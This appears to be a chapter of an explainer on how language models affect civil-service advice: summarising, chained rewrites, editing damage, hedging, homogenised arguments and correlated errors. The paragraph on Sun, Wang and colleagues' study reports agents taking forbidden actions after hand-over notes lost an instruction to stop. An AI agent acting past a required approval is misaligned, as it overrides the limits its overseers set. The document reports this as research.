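In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an earlier test with invented records, clinicians' summaries scored 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's scored 7.00. The clinicians included more relevant information and less padding, but the model was less likely to omit something important. Clinicians needed about seven minutes just to read each record, most of a ten-minute appointment. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, from October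 2026, reports the result in its title for summaries of expert guidance on knee injuries.

These results are more favourable to models than the comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch*. One reason may be that the models were compared here with doctors who are interrupted a dozen times an hour, rather than with experts preparing a digest. Officials who shorten papers for a minister before a deadline may be more like the doctors. The tests also measure different things. A judge can rate a summary as complete and useful without checking whether it would lead to the same treatment as the full record, and the knee study did not test decisions.

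### Four ways to read 63 documents

An office that summarises hundreds of documents must also decide how the model will read them. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge tested four methods on 63 United Nations documents about AI. They used each method to label important passages (known as coding) and group the labels into themes.

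In the first method, five experts read the documents themselves. In the second, analysts followed a written procedure to work with a customised version of GPT-4 through a chat window. In the third, a script sent each document to a GPT model. The fourth used a topic model, an older kind of program that finds words which often occur together.

| Method | Output | Quotations to check? |
|---|---|---|
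| GPT-4 with analysts | 713 codes, which the analysts grouped into 12 themes | Yes |
| Automatic script | 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes, later merged into 9 | Yes |
| Topic model | 14 rough topics | No |

All four methods found the same main subjects, including human rights, security and international cooperation. The experts also noticed unstated assumptions and connections, while the models missed important context. But Turobov and Coyle treated the experts' reading as the standard for depth, so the test could not reveal what the experts had overlooked. The test also used a 2024 model that had trouble with very long documents and did not always follow instructions.

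The script looked the most automatic, but people had to decide how to merge its 57 themes into nine. Turobov and Coyle consider whoever writes the merging rules the author of the result. Suppose a public consultation on the bridge produces three themes: lorry noise, damage from heavy vehicles and the cost of repairs. If an analyst merges damage with noise, the minister reads about a traffic problem and may think of a lorry ban. If the analyst merges damage with repair costs, the minister reads about a maintenance problem, and new bearings look like the natural answer. Both summaries would be accurate, and every code would still have a real quotation behind it.

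Turobov and Coyle recommend that a senior official in each department approve the method, and that analysts leave the first round of coding to the model but develop the themes themselves. They also want a written procedure for every such analysis, so that others can check how the evidence was produced. A department's data rules may restrict its choice of method from the start, because both GPT methods sent the documents to a commercial provider. A department that cannot allow this, and has no model of its own, has to choose between slow reading by experts and a topic model that gives no quotations to check.

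## What changes when a paper is rewritten at level after level?

A paper that passes through several levels may also pass through a language model several times. The section head asks for a clearer draft, the director for a shorter one and the minister's office for plain English. Each works from the previous version instead of the engineer's original report, so small changes could add up.

Rewriting a paper can change how confidently it states a claim. This is called certainty distortion. Unlike the loss of a caveat in a summary, it can happen even when the rewriter leaves nothing out.

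### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, start from a score *c* between 0 and 1 for the certainty a text expresses. For each rewrite they want the difference

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original).

A positive δ means the claim sounds more certain after the rewrite. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero.

Researchers cannot measure *c* directly from a sentence, and older programs that scored each text separately rated nearly everything as highly certain. The researchers therefore had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts without knowing which was the original. It chose one of five answers, from "clearly A" through "no clear difference" to "clearly B", and then judged the same pair again in the opposite order. If it picked a different text the second time, the researchers counted the pair as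 a tie.

To check the model's judgements, 129 people compared the certainty of 240 pairs of texts. The model's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human judgement, while a typical participant's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The model therefore predicts the general opinion at least as well as one ordinary reader does. But the participants agreed with each other only weakly, and the rates count slight changes as well as clear ones, so many of the changes would probably not mislead a minister.

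Five models rewrote 397 research findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of which the researchers had picked because they contained a word such as "suggests". Averaged over all the tasks, the models changed the certainty of 30% (GPT-5.4 nano) to 49% (Llama 3.3) of the sentences. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama raised and lowered it about equally in science and mostly lowered it in radiology.

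The highest rates, up to 75%, came when the models rewrote findings as if for *The New York Times*. Some of them switched to phrases such as "scientists have discovered", which leave no room for doubt. That task resembles what a minister's office does when it makes a technical paper readable. Larger models did somewhat better at it in two of the three families tested, and the largest ones differed in which way they erred:

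| News rewriting | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Journalists also change findings. When the same judge compared the findings with news stories about them, it found a change in 23.9% of cases. This is lower than every model's rate, but the journalists may have known more than the one sentence the models saw, and Belem and colleagues don't treat it as a controlled comparison.

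Two obvious remedies were disappointing. Setting the temperature to zero, which had made summaries less prone to sweeping conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, increased certainty distortion by 9–20%, mostly towards greater certainty. An office that adjusts this setting to fix one fault may therefore make the other worse. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty reduced the distortion rate for news rewriting from 64% to 42%. It also evened out the increases and decreases in certainty, which helps someone who reads hundreds of papers more than someone who has to make a decision from one.

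### Five rewrites in a row

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase a text five times, each time starting from its own previous version, and compared every version with the original. Most of the change in the science text came at the first rewrite, but in the radiology text the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share it had made less certain hardly changed.

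Forty per cent is a lot, but less than simple compounding would produce. If every pass had an independent 20% chance of hardening a sentence that was still intact, the share after five passes would be

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

The passes are therefore not independent. If we ignore sentences that a later pass toned down again, the last four passes hardened 20 of the 80 sentences that the first had left unhardened, or about 7% of the remaining sentences per pass. One likely reason is that some sentences are easier to harden than others, and the first pass hardens many of those. Another is that a model has less to change in a sentence it has already rewritten in its own style.

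The second reason would be weaker in a ministry, where people at different levels may use different models and ask for different things. A real chain could come closer to 67%. It could also do better than 40%, because a director who knows about bridges can put a "may" back. Belem and colleagues point out that nobody has run the same experiment on a chain of people.

Here is how the engineer's sentence might fare. The wording is invented:

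| Who | Request to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | None | The bearings may fail within five years if heavy traffic continues. |
| Section head | Make this clearer | If heavy traffic continues, the bearings could fail within five years. |
| Director | Shorten this | With current traffic, the bearings are likely to fail within five years. |
| Minister's office | Put this in plain English | The bearings will fail within five years. |

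The section head's version is harmless. The director's version turns the condition "if heavy traffic continues" into a description of current traffic. The minister's office then has little reason to keep it, because it reads as background. Someone who checked each version only against the one before might pass all three. The checker has to compare each version with the engineer's original sentence, as the researchers did.

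Rewriting can also weaken firm statements. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, had one model find a missing approval that should have stopped a task, another write a hand-over note, and another act on the note. After the notes were compressed through several simulated stages, 97% had lost or weakened the requirement to stop, often while still mentioning the approval. In a related test, 81% of the unrepaired notes led to a forbidden action. Restoring the explicit instruction to stop cut this to zero, but restoring only the unmet condition left it at 73%. An engineer who wants no heavy lorries on the bridge before an inspection should therefore write "do not reopen" rather than rely on readers to infer it from "inspection outstanding".

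Text does not always decay when models pass it along. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave a strong model short briefs containing twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, and had it reissue each brief six times. The model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tried, and all of them when it was also told to convey every fact and keep numbers and names word for word. A very small model kept only 61–82%.

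Zeng's models had to copy, whereas a director has to select and shorten, so the result is a best case. Copying the briefs also preserved errors. When Zeng planted a wrong name halfway along the small model's chains, it survived to the end in 83–100% of them. So a wrong date in the section head's draft would probably reach the minister as reliably as a correct one.

### Editing a document twenty times

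Readers know that a summary leaves out most of its source, but an edit should change only what the user asked to change. If a model is asked to add a paragraph on costs to the bridge paper and also alters a load limit four pages later, no one has a reason to check that page.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this damage with real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and subtitles. The researchers paired every editing task with its reverse. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so the researchers could measure damage without writing a correct answer for each task. Their programs compared content and ignored harmless differences, such as 200 g becoming 0.2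 kg.

Nineteen models each did ten such round trips per document, or 20 edits. The scores show how much of the original content was intact:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |

The three best models had thus damaged about 25% of the content on average. The loss slowed with each round trip, as it did with certainty. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing 5.7% per round trip, as it did on the first, only 56% of the content would have been left.

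The damage was less even than the averages suggest. In most round trips the strong models changed almost nothing, but occasionally they lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These few large failures caused about 80% of all the damage, so a section head who has checked five edits and found them perfect still knows little about the sixth. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader may notice because the document gets shorter. Stronger models more often kept the content but introduced errors into it.

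Longer documents lost more. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of a document of about 750 words but only 60% of one ten times as long, and even the longer one was much shorter than the engineer's report. Models did worse at splitting, merging and sorting than at local changes to wording, which is a problem for the official who merges comments from finance, the lawyers and the regional office. Irrelevant files in the working material also made results worse, and giving the models basic tools for reading files and running code did not help.

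Few ministry papers go through ten transformations and back again. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. In it, Microsoft calls the benchmark a stress test with limited human checking between steps, and says current products can reduce the damage through verification and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such products, but the original paper itself describes its set of tools as basic. The damage also depends heavily on the material. Python code, for example, lost less than 1% on average.

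The scores are for models from March 2026 and earlier. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, so the newest models very probably do less damage than the table shows. Even small losses matter for a long paper, because a model that kept 99% of the content on each round trip would still lose nearly 10% after ten.

An office can guard against unwanted edits without waiting for a perfect model. *RevGuard* (2026), a system for editing documents with models, sets in advance which parts an edit may change and blocks changes to anything else from being saved. An agent asked to correct a title then couldn't also delete a reference. The limits are hard to set because they have to be tight enough to prevent damage without blocking legitimate work. Any official with a word processor can do a cruder check by comparing the two files and looking for changes outside the paragraph that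 was supposed to change.

### Why a team of models may hedge more

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) found that AI-written reports were more cautious when a manager could require revisions, the opposite of what we would expect if rewriting usually makes claims sound surer. Teams of five AI agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports on 43 laptops from product data and customer reviews. Each laptop got one report from a flat team, whose manager could only comment, and one from a hierarchical team, whose manager could send work back for revision up to twice, much as a director does during clearance.

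The hierarchical teams' reports were no longer than the others but contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". They had 5.03 per thousand words instead of 3.30, or about two extra in a typical report. The first drafts did not differ in hedging. Writers added the extra hedges when the manager sent a draft back, typically keeping 88% of the text and adding qualifications to it.

A panel of five models rated the flat teams' reports slightly more useful and clearer. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which kind of team had written each one. They disagreed with each other and showed no clear preference overall. Counting hedges doesn't show which reports were better either, because adding "may" improves a claim when the evidence for it is weak. The hierarchy used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, than the flat teams did, without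 improving any of the measured qualities.

The two findings are compatible because the models were doing different jobs. In Belem and colleagues' experiment, a model restated somebody else's claim and nobody criticised the result. In the laptop experiment, a model had to satisfy a manager who found fault with its work but often couldn't say what was true, and adding a qualification is an easy way to answer such criticism. The measures also differ, since one compares the certainty of a particular claim with its source and the other counts cautious words anywhere in a report. The choice of model may matter too, because GPT-5.4, one of the five models in the teams, lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it when rewriting news.

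A single paper could therefore have both problems. Suppose the director returns the bridge paper for being "too strong". The section head's model might add that costs "could vary" and that further study "may be useful", but leave "the bearings will fail within five years" unchanged. The minister would get a paper that sounds careful but is still overconfident on the one point that decides the matter. Officials also write such papers without a model, and neither experiment shows whether models do it more.

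Agachan and colleagues suggest that a manager should send work back only when something checkable is wrong, such as a missing section or a claim that doesn't match the source. For example, a manager could ask why the draft uses "will" where the source report uses "may".

### From findings to advice

Somewhere in the chain, usually at the director's level, a paper shifts from describing a problem to recommending what to do about it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, found that models dropped causal caution at this point, meaning the refusal to conclude that one thing caused another when the evidence shows only that they occurred together.

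Okumura gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, six business cases that each made a weak causal claim. In one, staff wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI, but the firm had changed its working methods at the same time. The models named a specific problem with the causal claim in 92–100% of their answers when asked to examine the cases academically, but in 7–18% when asked for advice to use at a management meeting.

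Part of this gap comes from the wording of the requests. The academic one told the models to consider "causal relationships" and the practical one did not, so the experiment varied this reminder as well as the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.7 also graded all the answers, including its own, though Okumura checked 50 of them blind and agreed with 90% of the grades.

The individual cases are more useful to an official than the averages. In one of the six, the practical request was an open question about how the company should judge the evidence, and 34 of 40 answers were still cautious. In the other five, the user wanted help to propose, plan or explain a course of action they already had in mind, and only one of the 200 answers was cautious. A director who asks a model how to present the case for new bearings will probably hear little about other possible causes of the wear. A human adviser given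 the same instruction might not mention them either, but Okumura did not test human advisers.

The models could still give cautious answers. When Okumura sent a one-sentence follow-up asking them to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, between 71% and 100% of the incautious answers became cautious, depending on the model. But the follow-up only helps if somebody sends it before the paper goes to the next level and puts the new answer in the paper.

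### Fixed words for probability

Intelligence services had this problem long before language models. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national estimates, recalls a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65 percent, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

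Kent proposed to tie a few expressions to numbers. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" disliked putting figures on judgements, and the scheme did not become a rule in Kent's time. US Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, now contains a scale of this kind:

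| Chance | Permitted expressions |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain |

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, and low confidence in an estimate, based on one doubtful source, that a coup is 70% likely. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

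A fixed scale of probability terms helps reveal when rewriting has changed an estimate. "May" is compatible with nearly any probability, so nobody can prove that replacing it with "could" or "might well" changed the estimate. If the engineer has to use the scale and writes "unlikely", but the minister's page has "likely", a clerk or a simple program can find the discrepancy. The scale doesn't prevent such changes or show whether the engineer was right.

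Readers also keep using their own meanings. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, found that people misread the panel's probability words even when they had its definitions, and did better when the numbers appeared beside the words in the text. In the bridge case, the word alone could do real harm. If the engineer puts the chance of failure at 30%, the correct term is "unlikely", and a minister might stop reading there, although 30% is alarming for a bridge.

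Numbers may also survive rewriting by models better than words do. Zeng's strong model carried quantities through six hand-overs almost without loss, while Belem and colleagues' models kept rewriting "may". Nobody seems to have tested whether probabilities survive as well, but the engineer could try writing that the bearings have about a 30% chance of failing within five years if heavy traffic continues, and about 5% if lorries stay off the bridge. Both figures are needed, because a director who keeps only the 30% preserves the degree of certainty but again loses the case for a lorry ban.

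## Do language models make advice more alike, and does it matter?

A ministry that owns four hundred bridges receives several papers a year about worn bearings, each from a different engineer and section head. If all the section heads use the same model, their papers may become more alike. This is homogenisation, a narrowing of the range of arguments, options or wording across papers. Readers can detect it only by comparing papers, so a minister who reads one bridge paper a year would never notice.

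Advice papers can share wording, arguments, recommendations or errors, and similarity in one doesn't establish similarity in another. Two engineers may recommend new bearings for different reasons, and two papers may describe a "proportionate and timely intervention" while proposing different things. Most research has measured wording and arguments, which are easier to compare. Shared errors matter more to a minister, because a second opinion is less useful when it repeats the first one's mistakes.

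### Wording

Language models clearly do produce similar wording. The AI news site The Decoder describes a study of answers to real users' requests. When asked for a product description of iPhone cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The two models' answers were 81% similar on average. In nearly four out of five cases, a single model's answers were almost indistinguishable from each other.

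It is hard to tell from prose whether people who share phrases also share ideas. This is easier with computer programs, because they can do the same job with different code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied 61,565 programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. One measure compared the literal code, and another used a model trained to recognise programs that do similar things even when the code differs.

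After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, programs in the same contest became more alike in the text of their code. One example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that lets other people reproduce a result. Programmers had long favored 42, a reference to a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42 at least once.

Burtch found no significant convergence in contestants' approaches, but the estimate is imprecise. The data are also consistent with variety in approaches falling as fast as variety in the code itself. Approaches were somewhat more alike in contests with more AI-written comments, but this link was about half as strong as the one for the code itself.

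Variable names, data loading and plotting converged most, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. Burtch attributes this to people specifying some choices and delegating others. A contestant tells the assistant which method to use, but lets it name the variables and load the data.

The same distinction applies to an options paper. A section head who has chosen three options and asks Copilot to write them up has delegated only the wording, while one who asks "What can we do about worn bearings?" has also delegated the choice of options. Colleagues who ask the same question will probably get much the same list. Kaggle contestants also have a strong incentive to be different, because they are competing with each other. Burtch expects ideas to converge more where that incentive is weak, as it is for most section heads, who are rarely promoted for writing an unusual paper.

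### Arguments

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, tested what happens when a model chooses the argument. They gave five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax) the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates, in which invited writers each answered a question in a short essay. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments within a debate substantially overlapped.

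They then calculated a unique rate, the share of arguments with no match in a sample of a given size. The sample size has to be the same for people and models, because an argument is more likely to meet a match in a larger group. For a group of *N* arguments and a sample of *m*,

*U* = (1/*N*) Σ C(*N* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) / C(*N* − 1, *m* − 1),

where *d* is the number of matches that an argument has in the whole group, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that none of an argument's matches turns up in its sample.

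Suppose six officials write about the bridge. Three argue for new bearings, two for a lorry ban and one for another inspection. In a sample of three papers, each argument appears with two of the other five, which gives C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs. An argument for new bearings has two matches among the other five, and 3 of the 10 pairs contain neither, so its chance of being unique in the sample is 0.3. The chance is 0.6 for an argument for the ban and 1 for the argument for inspection. The average over all six is 52%. If the sample included all six papers, only the argument for inspection would be unique, and the average would be 17%.

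By this measure, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but give up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made much the same argument, while others wrote about religious purification, suburban life and the history of soap advertising.

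Each model answered every question several times, but the researchers kept only one representative argument per model, so the 3.4% figure leaves out the variation among a model's own answers. It therefore shows that different companies' models have very similar typical answers. The human writers were unusually varied, since editors who invite people to a debate presumably look for disagreement. Six officials who trained together and know what their minister likes might produce far fewer unique arguments than the newspaper's contributors.

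Asking for variety helped somewhat. When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as widely as possible, between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of its main arguments were unique. But these often differed from the arguments people had made, and a typical model recovered only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

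The most valuable idea in an options paper may be one that only one person has thought of. If a director asks a model for ten ways to deal with worn bearings, the list will probably include everything most engineers would suggest. But a detail in one engineer's report made the lorry ban attractive, so the model would need that report as well as the request for variety.

Many of the models' varied arguments had no counterpart in the human essays. Some may have been good ideas that nobody had thought of, and others padding. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether an argument was right or useful, so a higher unique rate is not necessarily better.

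The models' supporting points were also more alike. Among essays that defended the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often cited a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, while models relied on general principles and balanced, hedged proposals. When the researchers gave a model different writers' arguments, biographies and tones to work from, the share of unique points rose only to 18.4%. Losing particulars would matter in a bridge paper, because a minister can ask an engineer to check a claim that a bearing has worn by four millimetres in a year but can do little with a claim that early maintenance lowers lifetime costs.

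Kim and colleagues also tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models, which developers train on people's preferences and then use to train language models. All six tended to score essays with common arguments above essays with unique ones, though for one evaluator the difference was not significant for human-written essays. If developers train models with such scores, that may be one cause of the convergence. A ministry that used a model to grade drafts could also teach its officials to stick to common arguments.

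### From essays to policy papers

An essay is a rough stand-in for an options paper. An essay writer defends one claim, but an options paper is supposed to contain several, so one paper might include a wider range of ideas than five essays. The essay questions could also be answered from general knowledge, whereas staff work usually starts from documents about a particular case. Forty pages about one bridge should make the paper on it different from a paper on another bridge. But officials also write to a template for a reader whose tastes they know, which makes their papers more alike even without a model.

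Public comments on proposed regulations are closer to staff work. *DOCKET* (2026) compares model-written comments with real ones sent to US government agencies by companies, unions, campaigners and others. The models imitated the style and framing of real comments much better than their content. People addressed 46% of the provisions in a proposal and concentrated on a few, while the models addressed 78–99% and spread their claims evenly.

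An official who needs to check every clause might welcome such thorough coverage. But the agency also learns from what people choose to write about. If a haulage company writes ten pages about one clause, that clause probably threatens its business, and the agency would not learn this from ten comments spread evenly across the clauses.

Where a model's claim corresponded to one in a real comment, the model tended to agree more with government and industry than with labour groups and advocates. The researchers attribute part of this to the models' procedural and economic framing, which is also common in comments from industry and government. A ministry that asks a model to anticipate objections to a new rule may therefore underestimate those from workers. Some of the models were small, and the researchers limited how much reasoning the GPT-5 models did, so the best current systems may be more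 balanced.

### Recommendations

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) report a direct test of recommendations in the Harvard Business Review article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*. They asked seven leading models to choose between two strategies in each of seven business dilemmas, such as whether to compete through a distinctive product or a low price, whether to use technology to replace workers or to help them, and whether to favour long-term or short-term results.

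The models nearly always favoured making distinctive products, helping workers and thinking long term. They differed substantially on only one dilemma, whether to look for new markets or get more out of the existing business. Using only ChatGPT, the researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials in which they changed the prompt and more than 15,000 in which they changed the company's context.

| Change | Effect on the share of biased answers |
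|---|---|
| Different prompts, on distinctive products and helping workers | Fell by less than 2% |
| Different prompts, on the other five dilemmas | Generally moved by 22%, up or down |
| Reversing the order of the two strategies | Fell by 19% |
| Adding details about the organisation | Moved by 11% on average, up or down |

A "biased" answer here is one that follows the model's usual preference. The researchers did not determine which strategy would have been right for any of the companies, so they measured consistency rather than error. A distinctive product may well be the better choice for most companies.

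Suppose that competing on price is right for 30 companies out of 100, and selling a distinctive product is right for the other 70. An adviser who recommends a distinctive product to all of them is wrong 30 times. An adviser who recommends low prices to 30 companies picked at random is wrong 42 times on average, because 21 companies are wrongly told to compete on price and 21 are wrongly told to sell a distinctive product. The second adviser's recommendations are more varied but worse, because variety helps only when it matches the companies' circumstances.

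The weak effect of context is therefore more worrying than the preference itself. A discount grocer and a software start-up probably need different advice about prices, and Romasanta and colleagues point out that Walmart and Costco have done very well by keeping costs low. The effect of order is plainly a fault, because swapping two lines in a prompt changes nothing about the company. A director who lists the options in an order that suits them may also influence both the minister and the minister's chatbot.

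When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended both strategies at once. They call this the "hybrid trap", because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may fail at both. Governments can combine options more easily. A ministry could ban heavy lorries this year and replace the bearings next year, and a model that suggested this would have improved on the director's list.

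Nobody gave the same dilemmas to human consultants. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, discusses the result alongside a book by the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who argue that consulting firms often provide only an "impression of value". Consultants read the same business books and attend the same schools, so they may share many of the models' preferences.

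Telling models to disagree may not be enough to get varied recommendations. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this by asking people and 16 models to name, for instance, any city in the world. Depending on the group, participants were rewarded for any valid answer, for matching another participant or for giving a different answer. In the group rewarded for matching, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and two people 31%. In the group rewarded for differing, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

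The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing. Pairing different models reduced agreement, as did having a model write a long list and choose from it at random. An official who wants five different drafts should probably give each copy of the model a different option to develop, instead of telling all five to be original.

### What five advisers are worth

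A minister who consults several advisers hopes that their mistakes will partly cancel out. How much they cancel depends on error correlation, the degree to which the advisers are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. It is usually expressed as a number, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

Suppose that *n* advisers each have errors with variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

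σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Five advisers reduce the variance to a fifth if ρ is 0, but are no better than one if ρ is 1. In general, *n* advisers give the same variance as 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*) independent advisers. The next table applies this to five advisers who estimate how long the bridge's bearings will last, each with a typical error of two years (σ = 2).

| Error correlation | Independent advisers they are worth | Typical error of their average |
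|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.9 years |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 years |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.8 years |

Adding advisers barely helps when the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.77, even a thousand advisers would be worth only 1.3 independent ones. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the advisers tend to make, such as assuming every bridge carries normal traffic.

The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. On average, all three models overestimated the chance that the event would happen. Spiro contrasts their correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found typical of human forecasters.

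This comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. By this measure, two forecasters who both knew the true chance of every event would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had misjudged anything. If both said 70%, both would have an error of −0.3 if the event happened and 0.7 if it didn't. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects luck that no adviser could have foreseen. Spiro also did not calculate the correlation between human forecasters on the same questions, and all three models are old.

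Tasks with a definite right answer largely avoid that problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models classified about a thousand items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate models, so the correlation may not fall as models improve, even though they make fewer mistakes.

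An office might try to get an independent check by buying its second model from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models would both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, the rate for both together is

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, then 4.2% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate to 5%, while leaving the correlation at 0.36, reduces it to 2.0%.

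Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They tested 15 models whose internal workings are open to researchers, and read the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their written answers. Mixing families reduced how often both models accepted a false claim from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. An office that can make only one improvement should therefore probably choose a more accurate second model over one that is only from a different family.

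Correlated errors in models do more damage if people adopt them. Spiro tested whether forecasters had done so, using 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasters' shared prediction moved towards the predictions the models would have made, but only about as much as one would expect from people learning the truth. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. A busy official with no forecasting record to defend might be more likely to do so.

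Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, the forecasters tended to be wrong on the same topics as the models. This is weak evidence because it covers only five topics, but it suggests that models may have learned some errors from people. If so, when a minister asks a chatbot to check an official's judgement, the chatbot may repeat the official's mistake and appear to confirm it independently.

### A defence of monoculture

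Researchers use the word monoculture for a situation in which everyone makes a certain type of decision with the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can wipe out a region that grows a single crop. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the danger is smaller than it sounds. They mainly discuss companies that rank job applicants, and their argument goes roughly like this:

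1. The number of jobs stays the same, so a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people unemployed.
2. A shared algorithm makes it easier for some applicants to improve their chances and harder for others, so concern for applicants' freedom of action doesn't clearly favour either system.
3. Several independent algorithms do contain more information than one equally good algorithm, and they lead companies to try a wider range of people.
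4. Someone can combine those algorithms into a single one that uses all their information.
5. A monoculture built in this way can do as well as many separate algorithms, or better.

The claim about unemployment is hard to dispute if companies fill a fixed number of posts. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether companies share an algorithm or use separate ones. A shared algorithm could still shut out a particular group by ranking all its members last. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can also do this, because an applicant whom every company ranks second may never get an offer. They add that discrimination is easier to find in a single algorithm. Similarly, a council with one summarising tool can test it by changing "he" to "she", as Rickman did, but would have trouble testing fifty social workers.

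On freedom of action, a single algorithm gives applicants one system to study and manipulate, while separate algorithms favour people with the time and money to apply everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that averaging several algorithms' scores would make manipulation less rewarding, because a trick that raises one score would barely change the average.

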